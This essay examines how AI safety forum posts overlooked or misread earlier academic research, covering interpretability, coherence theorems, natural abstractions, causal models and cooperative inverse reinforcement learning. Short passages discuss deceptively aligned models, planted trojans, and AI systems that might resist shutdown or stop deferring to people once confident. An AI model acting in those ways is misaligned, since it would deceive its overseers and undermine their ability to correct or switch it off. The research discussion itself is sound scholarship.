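Three months before the steering post, Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, made a broader accusation. In the fifth part of his "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", he wrote that the AI safety interpretability community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. To show how narrow the community was, he cited a survey of interpretability he had co-written. One of its 21 subsections was about circuits, the community's most popular approach, and the community's work made up a significant part of only four.

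This count is weaker evidence of reinvention than it might seem, because it depends on how he and his co-authors divided up the field, and a small community can't cover every topic. It does show how much outside research the community could have overlooked. His three verbs also amount to different accusations, since someone who reinvents a method has duplicated work, while someone who renames one may have done entirely new experiments under a confusing label. His examples are uneven in this respect.

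Casper began with program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs from a description or examples of what they should do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability guess what algorithm a network has learned and then test the guess. Casper argued that guessing an algorithm is much like synthesizing a program, a problem so hard that textbooks discuss its difficulty. He said researchers had made guessing look easy by studying networks that do very simple tasks. He listed existing methods for turning networks into decision trees or short programs, and he thought some of them were outpacing the mechanistic interpretability community at its own goals. He conceded that these methods had not yet scaled well or solved many practical problems.

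One commenter found the connection interesting but thought it "far too strong" to call this reinvention. Another pointed out that Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two leading figures in the field, had already compared their work to reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled form. Casper replied that they had drawn an analogy without adopting any methods from it. By his own account, then, the community had neglected the older tools rather than repeated the older work, and it might have made faster progress if it had used them.

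Casper's best-documented example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called these neurons "polysemantic" in 2020 and used the word "superposition" for how networks store many features together. Casper found similar ideas in earlier machine learning research. Bengio and colleagues had studied "entangled" representations by 2012, and there were enough papers on disentangling them for a survey. A 2016 paper on word meanings had already used the words "polysemous" and "superposition". In 1989, Thorpe had described how a representation can hold more concepts than it has dimensions. Casper thought Olah's group knew about the entanglement research but had mentioned it only briefly and without a citation. He added that a later paper by the group discussed related work much more thoroughly.

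This is good evidence of missing citations and of a split in vocabulary, and Casper said the difference in terms had confused and limited him. The evidence of duplicated work is weaker. One commenter doubted that any older paper on entanglement had made the same points with very similar experiments. Casper replied that the problem went beyond citations, because Olah's group had started a line of research that was causing confusion and redundant work. The commenter answered that the charge would be more convincing with a case where someone "did this work here and claimed it was new" when it already existed in another paper. In his post, Casper doesn't identify any experiment that Olah's group repeated.

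Casper's other examples are weaker still. He considered detecting deceptive alignment almost identical to detecting trojans. A deceptively aligned model behaves well until it has an opportunity to pursue different goals, while a trojan is a harmful behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that a trigger sets off. A commenter called the comparison a big stretch, because whether a model is deceptive depends partly on how it reasons, and deception does not reliably produce behaviour that looks very different. Casper himself wrote that many safety researchers already understood the connection and were doing excellent work on trojans. He also criticized "contrast consistent search", a 2022 method for detecting whether a model treats a statement as true, for its name and for its inventors' failure to engage with existing research on probes. The complaint about citation is fair, but he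 described his own objections to the name as nitpicks.

### When reframing is useful

Some readers rejected the idea that reinventing and reframing are bad. One strongly downvoted the post largely for this reason and linked to another LessWrong post, "Nothing New: Productive Reframing". The commenter argued that people don't see everything that follows from what they know, so a new description can be a shortcut to conclusions they would otherwise miss. They added that working something out again teaches you how to solve such problems, which looking up the answer doesn't do. Another commenter thought it quite normal for two groups to study the same thing under different names, and said the names can help distinguish different interpretations.

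Superposition is a decent example for this side. "Entanglement" suggests that representations are mixed up and should be separated, while "superposition" suggests asking how many features a network can store. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, the size of GPT-2-XL's activations, two random directions are within about 4 degrees of a right angle 99% of the time. A network can therefore use far more than 1,600 directions with only slight interference. Someone who thinks in these terms may well design different experiments from someone trying to disentangle a representation.

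But none of this is a reason to omit the citation. A researcher can present superposition as a new way to look at entanglement, and a reader who knows both names can then use both sets of papers. Rediscovering a result mainly benefits the person who does it. A student who proves a known theorem without help has learned something, but shouldn't publish it as new. Casper answered that reframing can be productive but isn't reliably so, and that in the cases he had listed it mostly kept researchers isolated from one another.

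### The citation the causal scrubbing authors forgot

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a method called causal scrubbing on the Alignment Forum. A commenter on Casper's post noticed that it seemed closely related to research on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, and wondered whether the method was another rediscovery.

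Both approaches test an explanation of a network by replacing some of its internal activations. Suppose you think a network decides whether two numbers add up to more than 10 by first calculating their sum. In causal scrubbing, you might run it on 3 and 4 but replace the activations that supposedly hold the sum with those from 5 and 2. If you are right, the answer should stay the same, because both sums are 7. In the tests Geiger's group uses, you might insert the activations from 9 and 6 and check that the answer changes to "yes", as it should if you are right.

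One of the causal scrubbing authors replied that they had been "quite familiar" with the work of Geiger and colleagues before writing the post, and considered it importantly different. "Though it seems like we forgot to cite it," the author added, "whoops." They hoped a forthcoming paper would fix the omission.

If we accept this account, the post lacked a citation but the work was not a reinvention, though readers of the original post couldn't have known that. Steinhardt has described the general problem. When he skims a post on a familiar idea, he can't tell whether the author has something new to add, is trying to explain the idea better, or has never heard of the earlier work, so he usually stops reading. Here the authors already knew how their work related to the earlier research and could have said so in one sentence.

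*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) later argued that its theory provides a common language for many interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing and steering. This supports the commenter's suspicion that the approaches are closely related, although methods that fit the same theory can still differ in useful ways.

### The grokking post and its paper

Nanda's 2022 post on modular arithmetic, which had no related-work section, dealt with a phenomenon called grokking. A small network learning to add numbers modulo 113 first memorizes its training examples. Much later in training, it fairly suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Nanda worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ as waves and combines them with trigonometric identities such as

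$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Because waves repeat, they suit arithmetic in which the numbers start again from zero after 112.

The grokking analysis seems to have had trouble moving from the forum to the preprint server arXiv. Dan H wrote in a comment that an arXiv moderator had apparently liked its content. He thought that formatting was probably a large part of the trouble, and that arXiv is more likely to accept work in a standard conference format than a blog post exported automatically into a paper template.

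Nanda and four co-authors, including Steinhardt, then published the research as *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Its related-work section covers earlier studies of grokking, sudden changes during training, and interpretability. A major machine-learning conference accepted the paper, so its referees evidently did not think somebody had already done the work. Readers of the post, however, had to work out for themselves what was new. As with the earlier steering post, moving from a forum to an academic format improved the description of prior work and left the central result in place.

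### How far the two communities have come together

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe give a historical explanation for cases like these in *Mechanistic?* (2024). They say that natural language processing researchers already had a community working on interpretability when a separate "mechanistic" one formed. As a result, "mechanistic" came to have a cultural meaning as well as technical ones. It could refer to a method that reveals causes inside a network, or to any work by members of the newer community. On this account, a researcher could miss a relevant paper because colleagues did not read its authors, even if a search would have turned up its title.

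The separation has since narrowed, at least among leading researchers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long survey by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, includes Casper, Nanda and Geiger among its authors, along with several academics who worked on language models outside the safety community. Casper had accused the community of ignoring outside research, Nanda was one of its best-known members, and Geiger had written the work that was left out of the causal scrubbing post's citations by mistake. A newcomer who starts with this survey will find both lines of research in one place. But the survey doesn't show whether people who write ordinary forum posts read more widely than they did in 2023, because researchers who agree to write a survey together probably already read each other's papers.

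## What did theoretical posts miss in earlier research?

Theoretical posts are harder to compare with earlier work than interpretability posts, because they usually have no experiment to rerun. An author can also cite the right theorem but get it wrong, and later authors may rely on the post without checking the theorem.

### Coherence theorems

An agent that maximizes expected utility gives every outcome $x$ a score $u(x)$, weights the scores by how likely its action $a$ makes each outcome, and picks the action with the highest total:

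$$EU(a) = \sum_i p(x_i \mid a)\,u(x_i).$$

For about fifteen years, people in AI safety argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would behave like this, because any agent that doesn't can be exploited. The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose you prefer vanilla to strawberry, strawberry to chocolate, and chocolate to vanilla, and will pay a cent to swap a flavour for one you prefer. If you start with vanilla, you will pay to swap it for chocolate, then strawberry, then vanilla again, which leaves you with the ice cream you started with and three cents less. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses cases like this to argue that such preferences are irrational, since you end up paying for something you could have kept for free.

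Forum authors often said that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. They usually added that agents who maximize expected utility would probably seek power and resist being shut down, so the claim became part of the case that advanced AI is dangerous. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, looked up the theorems and argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them proves the claim.

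| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't prove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | It has nothing to do with exploitation |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar results from other axioms | They have nothing to do with exploitation |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns beliefs, not preferences |
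| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict only the agent's beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

Thornley focused on completeness, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Given any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He pointed out that an agent might do neither. Suppose it has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and has no preference. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference with the dollar added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences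 are incomplete.

Such an agent can also be vulnerable to a money pump. Someone could offer it the egg, or the chance to move on to a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It may move on, because it has no preference between the egg and the album. If the gap in its preferences is wide enough, it also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it may choose the latter, although it could have had the egg without losing the dollar.

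Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. He also proved that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead. Suppose it turned down $A$ and now faces $B$ and $C$. The policy rules out $B$ if $B$ is worse than $A$. This would go against the agent's preferences only if $C$ were worse than $B$. But then both would be worse than $A$, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken $A$.

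Economists had studied incomplete preferences for decades. Commenters on the post quoted Robert Aumann's 1962 work on the subject and a 2001 paper by Dubra and colleagues. One standard approach replaces the single utility function with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of them, and the agent ranks $X$ at least as high as $Y$ only if every function in the set agrees:

$$X \succeq Y \iff \mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)] \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

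If the functions disagree, the agent has a preferential gap. John Wentworth had also discussed incomplete preferences in an earlier forum post, "Why Subagents?", which Thornley cited.

The writers Thornley criticized knew of the theorems and often named them. They needed to read the theorems' assumptions, and a longer list of references would not have helped. Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who said he had derived the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from "a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked the completeness axiom, and part of his argument simplified a 1987 paper that had assumed all the axioms except one. Thornley lists 14 papers, posts and other texts in which he found the same error.

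Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, warned at the top of *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that she hadn't read everything on the topic even on LessWrong, "let alone more broadly". The warning was candid, but it gave readers no way of knowing which part of the argument to check.

### The replies to Thornley

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong thought the title was plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and concern coherence. He compared it to saying there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. He also found completeness quite reasonable, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system without it. Thornley replied that people could call whatever they liked "coherence theorems", but that nobody had proved the specific claim he was denying.

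On the specific claim, Thornley seems to be right. None of the critics in the thread produced a theorem that proves it. Their better objections were about whether incomplete preferences would matter in practice. One commenter argued that an agent that sticks to its past choices will eventually behave as if its preferences were complete. Thornley agreed that this could happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but said it might take very long or never happen. Another wrote that decision theory deals only with behaviour, whatever goes on inside the agent. Thornley answered with a version of the ice cream example. Whether a person trading in circles loses anything depends on whether they care about flavours or about the sequence of trades, so nobody can predict that they will stop without first saying what their preferences are about.

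A commenter also found a flaw in the policy that a good referee might have caught before publication. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for its lottery ticket, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers $49 for the worthless ticket, the agent must refuse under the policy because it has already turned down $50. Thornley agreed, and restricted the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about uncertain outcomes in the meantime.

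The dispute did push people to be more precise. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) first specifies its setting, where each action has only one possible result and the agent cares about the state of the world at a final time. Readers can see where the theorem applies, which was not true of most of the texts on Thornley's list.

A false claim about published mathematics therefore went uncorrected for more than a decade, though an hour spent reading the original theorems would have exposed it. There may be other reasons to believe that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. One commenter suggested that such agents are a simple and natural kind that powerful training methods are likely to produce. But the mistake may have kept researchers from pursuing a line of research. Thornley has since proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being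 shut down, and anyone who thought such preferences guaranteed that an agent would be exploited had a reason to dismiss that design without trying it.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth did cite earlier research in his own work on natural abstractions, but he missed the field closest to his central claim, that very different minds will arrive at the same concepts. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of his work by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, illustrates the idea with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because noise washes out the effects of the hairs before they reach the mouse. A dog or a robot watching the same cat would probably ignore the hairs too.

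Wentworth tried to make this mathematical. Imagine a chain of variables $X_0, X_1, X_2, \ldots$ in which each depends only on the one before, like a message that people whisper along a line. A standard result in information theory is that the information they carry about the start can never increase:

$$I(X_0; X_{n+1}) \le I(X_0; X_n).$$

It can't fall below zero either, so it eventually levels off. Wentworth's "Telephone theorem" adds that any information that survives in the limit is carried by quantities that stay exactly the same along the chain. He regarded these quantities as candidates for natural abstractions.

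Wentworth drew openly on statistics. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, a reading guide by the reviewers, includes his attempt to generalize the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from the 1930s. The theorem is roughly that if a fixed number of figures can summarize any number of independent measurements without losing relevant information, the measurements must come from a particular group of distributions, the exponential family. For a bell curve, for example, the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares are enough. Wentworth also pointed out that one of his definitions amounts to a well-known sampling method.

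He left out work by machine learning researchers, who had been asking for years whether separately trained networks learn the same concepts. Some of their evidence supports him, since image networks often develop similar internal features. But Li and colleagues had already found features that appeared in one network but not in others, and in 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen found that different training runs of the same language model generalized differently. Chan also co-wrote a 2023 study in which networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations.

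Chan, Lang and Jenner also point to the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data $X$ into a summary $T$ while keeping what is useful for predicting something else, $Y$. In the version they consider most similar to Wentworth's idea, one looks for the summary that minimizes

$$H(T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $H(T)$ measures how much information the summary contains and $\beta$ sets how much predictions matter. Wentworth wanted to find summaries that keep what is relevant far away, which is a similar trade-off. The formula doesn't solve his problem, because somebody has to choose $Y$, but he could have used it to explain what he was adding.

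In at least one case he had considered related work and decided against using it. He told the reviewers that partial information decomposition, an existing way to measure the information that several variables share, was not useful for his purposes because it deals with small systems and he was interested in very large ones. One sentence explaining this in the relevant post would have been enough.

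The reviewers' section "Little engagement with existing work" is only a few paragraphs long, and they worried as much about the lack of experiments. Wentworth described his hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and in April 2021 he announced a project to test it. Almost two years later there had been no major tests, while the reviewers thought interpretability researchers were already making progress on the same question. Someone who knew the machine-learning literature might have started with those experiments and used the results to guide the theory. This missed opportunity is the most plausible harm from not engaging with that literature, though Wentworth might well have preferred to do the theory first anyway.

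Reading earlier research would not have spared Wentworth the work of proving the Telephone theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner don't say that anyone had already proved it, and they were the first to write out a full formal proof. They also found a claim that more citations would not have fixed. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that a much smaller summary can capture the information relevant far away, but his theorems did not address the size of the summary. He replied that he had been a bit overexcited and had made too strong a claim.

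Authors on this subject also miss each other's posts. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) was essentially finished when someone pointed out that another forum post covered much of the same ground. Its author published it anyway, with a two-sentence note at the top that named the earlier post and said the new one approached the subject from a slightly different angle. The note gives readers of either post a reason to look at the other.

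The two literatures now at least appear on the same reading list. The *Natural abstractions* page of an online survey of alignment research lists Wentworth's later work with David Lorell alongside "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", an academic paper that also argues that AI systems converge on a shared model of reality.

### Finite factored sets

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, developed finite factored sets as a new way to reason about cause and time. In the standard approach, associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a researcher chooses some variables and draws arrows from causes to effects. Garrabrant starts with a set of possible worlds and looks for independent factors that together pick out each world exactly once. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. $X$ comes before $Y$ if $Y$'s history contains all of $X$'s history and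 at least one more factor.

Suppose one computer sends another a bit, and 10% of bits arrive flipped. The sender transmits a 1 only 20% of the time. You have records of both computers' bits but don't know which one was the sender. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two bits, and let $Z$ record whether they differ. If $X$ was the sent bit, errors are equally common whether $X$ is 0 or 1. But they occur in about 31% of cases where $Y$ is 1 and only 3% where $Y$ is 0. The data therefore suggest that $X$ and $Z$ are the independent factors. The history of $X$ is just $X$, while that of $Y$ contains both $X$ and $Z$, so $X$ came first. You couldn't tell from the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ alone which way an arrow between them should point.

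In the discussion of Stephen Casper's accusations about reinvention, a commenter complained that the forum's knowledge of causality was "frozen at Pearl's 2008 textbook". The commenter had not seen any post on finite factored sets mention causal representation learning, the study of how to reason about causes when the variables aren't given. They thought someone who didn't know the work of the hundreds of researchers on this question was unlikely to find anything new.

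Another commenter replied that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and had explicitly extended it to questions it does not handle well. The critic had linked to a survey of causal representation learning, but as far as this commenter could tell, the survey described the problem of finding the right variables without solving it. The commenter wrote, "Many people have thought about it but there is only one Garrabrant," but agreed that people in alignment are quite insular and often reinvent the wheel.

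The reply shows that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work, but it does not answer the complaint about the newer field, which even someone who knows Pearl very well could easily miss. The critic did not claim that anyone had anticipated Garrabrant's theory, and called it a distinct approach to a shared question. This suggests that a literature search would have changed the introduction more than the theorems. It might also have brought in readers who could test the theory on images or other real data. Garrabrant has since written a paper on "factored space models" with five co-authors, including Lang from the review of Wentworth's work.

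### Simulators and Friston

In a comment on Nate Soares's post about why alignment research doesn't seem to add up, one reader wrote that if people had built on Karl Friston's work, the field's understanding of agency and of predictive systems, "now called 'simulators'", could have advanced several years faster.

Forum authors use the word "simulator" for a language model that has learned to predict text. To continue a dialogue between a doctor and a patient, such a model has to work out what each would say next, so it can imitate both without having the goals of either. Friston, a neuroscientist, also starts with prediction. In his theory, a brain keeps a guess $q$ about the hidden causes $s$ of its observations $o$, and tries to reduce a quantity called free energy:

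$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big) - \log p(o).$$

The first term measures how far the guess is from the best possible one, and the second measures how surprising the observations are. An animal can reduce the first by revising its guess, and the second by acting, for instance by moving into the shade when it is hotter than it expects to be. Training a language model on a fixed text also reduces surprise, but the model can't change the text. Someone who knew both theories would naturally ask what happens when a predictor's output affects what it has to predict next, as it does when a chatbot talks to a user.

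That is a good question, and Friston's work might have led people to it sooner. But of the claims about lost time considered here, this one has the least support. The commenter doesn't name a result that the forum authors rediscovered or a mistake they would have avoided. The estimate of several years also depends on whether researchers could have learned much about simulators before language models were good enough to study.

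### What a value-learning paper has to cite

A search can also turn up far more work than anyone could discuss. The forum post "Alignment gaps" listed older fields that alignment researchers had neglected, and a commenter was glad to learn about argumentation games, which resemble a proposal to have AI systems debate each other. But the commenter thought some of the complaints were like criticizing a paper on human psychology for not citing one on mice. Value learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they say and do, was a harder case. The post recommended a book on reasoning with preferences, but the commenter doubted that many value-learning papers would benefit from a comparison with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people handle risk, or with nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion.

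The author replied that nobody has to cite everything relevant, but that authors should browse the literature using similar keywords. If something looks close, they should mention it, explain why it doesn't apply, use it, or show which problem it fails to solve. The author called merely citing other people's work a "metrics game" and said that what matters is letting readers relate one piece of work to another.

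These options are sensible but don't settle what counts as close. A better test is whether the older work would change the method or its results. Suppose a person turns down a coin toss that pays $110 for heads and costs $100 for tails. If losing a dollar hurts $\lambda$ times as much as winning one pleases, the refusal implies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(110) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(100) < 0,$$

so $\lambda$ is more than 1.1. An AI system that leaves out this aversion to losses has to explain the refusal in some other way, and may conclude that the person is far more cautious about money in general than they are. A paper on learning values from gambles should therefore discuss prospect theory. A paper on learning which of two summaries people prefer probably needn't.

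### When readers know a paper but misread it

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two co-authors published a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). They described a game in which a person and a robot share the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from the person's behaviour. In a follow-up paper, they showed why such a robot might let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action worth an unknown amount $u$ to the person. It can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait for the person, who will allow the action only if $u$ is positive. Waiting is at least as good as either alternative:

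$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[u], 0).$$

If $u$ is 10 with a probability of 60% and −10 otherwise, acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6. But if the robot is certain that $u$ is 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting. Critics on LessWrong call this the problem of fully updated deference. They argued that a robot that had learned all it could from people would stop deferring to them, even if it had learned something wrong.

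About a decade later, Hadfield-Menell complained on Twitter that forum readers had misunderstood CIRL and had spent more time defending their misreading than trying to understand him. He had meant it as a precise language for analysing a class of alignment problems, but they had attacked it as a proposed solution. He did not object to people calling its assumptions unrealistic, but he thought they had used that criticism only to declare the approach a dead end. As a result, he thought, there was "shockingly little connection" between the forum's work and research on how to act well with incomplete information.

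Habryka disagreed strongly. He counted more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about CIRL on LessWrong, and said he had spent more than 50 hours on it. Russell had publicly presented the idea as a solution to much of the alignment problem, so responding to that claim made sense. Habryka also could not find any LessWrong comment in which Hadfield-Menell corrected the misunderstanding. Hadfield-Menell replied that he had explained it in person to a great many of the site's users, and that people should judge his ideas by his papers, not by a book he didn't write.

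Chan, who had worked in the same research centre as Hadfield-Menell, agreed with parts of both accounts. Hadfield-Menell had explained his view to Chan in about 2017, and Chan regretted never writing it up. He guessed that the typical LessWrong commenter had not read the paper. But Rohin Shah, another researcher from the centre, had written on the forum that CIRL was "not meant to be a blueprint" for a safe AI system, so anyone who read his posts could have seen the correction. Academics had made the same mistake. According to Chan, referees treated later papers in this line of work as failed attempts at an algorithm, and "embarrassingly" few understood the distinction.

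Critics could reasonably object to Russell's public claims, but Hadfield-Menell fairly complained that they attributed those claims to the paper. Many of those 100 posts would pass if the only test were whether they cited the closest earlier work. It would have been more useful to state which version of the idea the post addressed, such as CIRL as Russell presents it in his book, and whether the objection also applied to the paper. Chan thought that about 25 hours spent using CIRL to analyse a few of the alignment proposals forum readers already cared about could have substantially improved the conversation.

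The clearest damage in these cases involved work that people had cited. The false claim about coherence theorems spread through texts that cited the theorems, and the dispute over CIRL arose from a famous paper. Better searching would probably have helped Wentworth most, by leading him to experiments on his hypothesis, and changed little in Garrabrant's mathematics. Requiring forum authors only to list related work would therefore not have exposed the worst of these errors, which someone had to find by reading the sources.

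## Why do authors of forum posts leave prior work out?

Searching for earlier work takes an author hours, and much of the benefit goes to readers. That alone could make omissions common, even if every author thought prior work mattered. The other explanations concern what authors think of academic research, how they learned to do research, and whether reading prior work first makes people less original.

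### Who pays for a search and who benefits

Suppose that a search takes $c$ hours and has a probability $p$ of finding something that saves the author $B$ hours, such as a reusable proof or a report that an approach has already failed. An author who counts only their own time will search if

$$pB > c.$$

In an invented example, a search for prior work takes 8 hours and has a 25% chance of saving the author 20. The author expects to save 5 hours, which is less than the search takes, and skips it. But the post will also have 200 readers, and if the search succeeds, each of them saves 12 minutes because they can see which part is already known. That comes to 40 hours, or 10 on average when we include searches that find nothing. The 8-hour search would therefore save the author and readers an average of 15 hours in total.

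If $n$ readers each save $r$ hours, the search is worthwhile for the whole group when

$$p(B + nr) > c.$$

In the example, searching is worthwhile for the author only if the chance of success is at least 40%, but it benefits the group whenever the chance is above about 13%. A self-interested author will therefore skip searches whose chance of success falls between these figures. The gap grows with the number of readers, so skipping the search wastes the most time on the most popular posts.

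A referee changes the author's side of the calculation. If leaving out prior work raises the chance of rejection by $q$, and a rejection costs the author $R$ hours of revising and resubmitting, the author will search if

$$pB + qR > c.$$

With $R$ at 40 hours, an increase of 7.5 percentage points is enough to make the 8-hour search break even, so the referee needn't catch many omissions. However, the author now gains by doing whatever satisfies the referee, which may take much less than 8 hours of reading.

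For an established forum author, $q$ is close to zero. A commenter on the essay in which Hanson proposed his "situate" norm saw this as the main obstacle to the norm, since academia has peer review and informed readers to enforce its norms. Another thought that following the norm would reduce an essay's reach unless everyone complied, and a third said that the average reader doesn't want such material because it is "for writers to communicate to writers". Voting may add to the problem if readers mainly upvote ideas that seem new.

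Free publishing also lets authors post an idea without searching for prior work and rely on commenters to say who had it first. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Publish or Perish*, who had just moved there from neuroscience, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown" and thought other communities should copy the Alignment Forum. The commenter argued that experts discuss journal articles in private, whereas anyone can read the comments on a post.

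*Against EA community received wisdom*, an EA Forum post, defends peer review on the grounds that decision-makers lack the time, and often the ability, to judge all technical work themselves. Many communities have tried to design the best institution for finding the truth together, and peer review is the one that spread to practically every academic discipline. This is decent evidence that peer review meets a need, though it could also have spread because universities and funders copied one another. Neither argument settles whether commenters supply the missing references. Participants in *Review AI Alignment posts* had doubts about commenters' technical knowledge.

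A better argument for searching late is that it saves time. *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement* reproduces a Twitter argument about LessWrong and academia in which Esben Kran suggested turning 100 ideas into 10 LessWrong posts, 2 workshop papers and 1 conference paper. If each search takes 8 hours, an author who searches before every post spends 80 hours searching, while one who waits for the workshop papers spends 16. But readers see all ten posts, and the author who waits never searches for prior work on eight of them.

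The effort of searching for prior work explains why people reinvent ideas better than it explains why they leave out citations. The causal scrubbing team and Wentworth both left out work they already knew, so an easier search would not have helped them.

### "There is nothing there for us"

The researcher who campaigned for related-work sections in 2022 remembers that some people refused because they thought the academic literature contained nothing of value to them, which in the model means putting $p$ near zero. They thought either that their topics were too unusual or that academics were too unreasonable.

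Forum authors had some grounds for leaving prior work out. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong described publishing on existential risk from AI in academia, especially before 2022, as "absolute hell". If referees rejected such papers, a journal search would have found few of them. The campaigner also agrees that academic papers rarely contain the exact answer one wants, and that people who dismissed AI safety research as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong. But papers often contain useful ideas, which an author who searches only for a complete answer will overlook.

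Some of the distrust is about academia as an institution. Habryka argued on Twitter that modern academia is not a great engine of progress, and that companies, industrial laboratories and independent researchers deserve more of the credit. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who argued the other side, conceded that he had overstated academia's role, but maintained that most of these people rely on academic training and publish in academic venues. People who distrust universities may still read their papers, as Habryka did with the CIRL paper, which he says he read more than five times.

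Academics leave out forum work too. Another participant, Arun Jose, pointed out that technical discussion of alignment began on LessWrong. In his experience, it was far more common for academics entering the field to skip even a basic literature review. Hadfield-Menell said he had read a lot of this literature between 2014 and 2016, but agreed that many people now join the field "without doing their homework". If both groups ignore each other's work, contempt for academia can't be the whole explanation. Each group may read what its own members recommend.

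### Reluctance to share credit

The campaigner also recalls that some people were very put off by related-work sections because they felt forced to share credit with academics. This is plausible, because an author whose standing depends on seeming original has a reason not to mention predecessors. But the evidence is one person's memory of what others said several years earlier, and no author gave this reason in the disputes over steering, refusal or natural abstractions.

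This motive also cannot explain reinvention, because an author has to know about a paper to withhold credit from it. At most, the motive discourages authors from looking for prior work.

Leaving out prior work is probably also a poor strategy. It works only until a commenter names a predecessor, and then readers may wonder what else the author left out. An author can also use the related-work section to argue that the earlier work is bad, as the campaigner recommends. Forum researchers who want academics to cite them are in a weak position to complain if they don't cite academics. Part of the campaigner's original motive was to get academics to notice good independent work.

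### Starting before reading

Some experienced researchers advise newcomers not to read much before they start. In his guide to entering mechanistic interpretability, updated in September 2025, Neel Nanda tells them to learn the bare minimum and then learn the rest by doing research. He allows at most a month for the basics. Newcomers then spend two to four weeks on small projects lasting one to five days each, and he tells them not to worry about novelty at this stage. He says people from academic backgrounds often make the mistake of reading papers for months before they write any code.

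This is good advice for learning a craft. Someone who has tried to find a direction in a network's activations will understand a paper about such directions much better. Nanda also wants newcomers to read some papers along the way and to go back for more when they notice a gap. He warns that people who catch up by reading the literature may pick a topic the field has already moved on from, which is a risk of reading without guidance.

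But he describes most of these projects as throwaways and treats writing them up as optional. If a newcomer publishes a five-day exercise as a research post, readers get a project that its author designed without checking whether it was new. The problem then comes from the decision to publish, and a line saying "I did this for practice and haven't looked for earlier work" would solve most of it.

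### Little training in how to read papers

By 2026, the campaigner had come to think that junior researchers usually do care about the literature but don't know how to use it. They may never have learned how to read a paper quickly or check that they have understood an idea, so the 8 hours in the example might be 30 for them.

Many forum authors have no supervisor to teach them to look for prior work. The professor who commented on Hanson's essay gets tired of telling every student to find out what is already known as soon as they have an idea. Even students seem to need reminding, and an independent author has nobody to remind them. Someone who writes for both forums and refereed outlets worried that many forum authors have never written a refereed paper and never develop the skills for it. This person thought such authors can easily convince themselves that they are making progress when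 a referee would quickly show that their work duplicates something they hadn't heard of.

Hadfield-Menell blamed poor "research literacy" for much of his trouble with LessWrong readers, and gave one checkable example. A 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey cited a 2017 paper that Hadfield-Menell had written with Smitha Milli. Carey said he was relaxing the assumption that an AI system knows what people want except for some unknown parameters, so that the system's model could be wrong. A reader would infer that the 2017 paper had not considered wrong models. But Hadfield-Menell quoted a sentence from it in which he and Milli said they had analysed how a robot's performance suffers when it is wrong about what people care about or how rational they are. If his account is fair to Carey, the 2018 paper cited the right work but misdescribed it.

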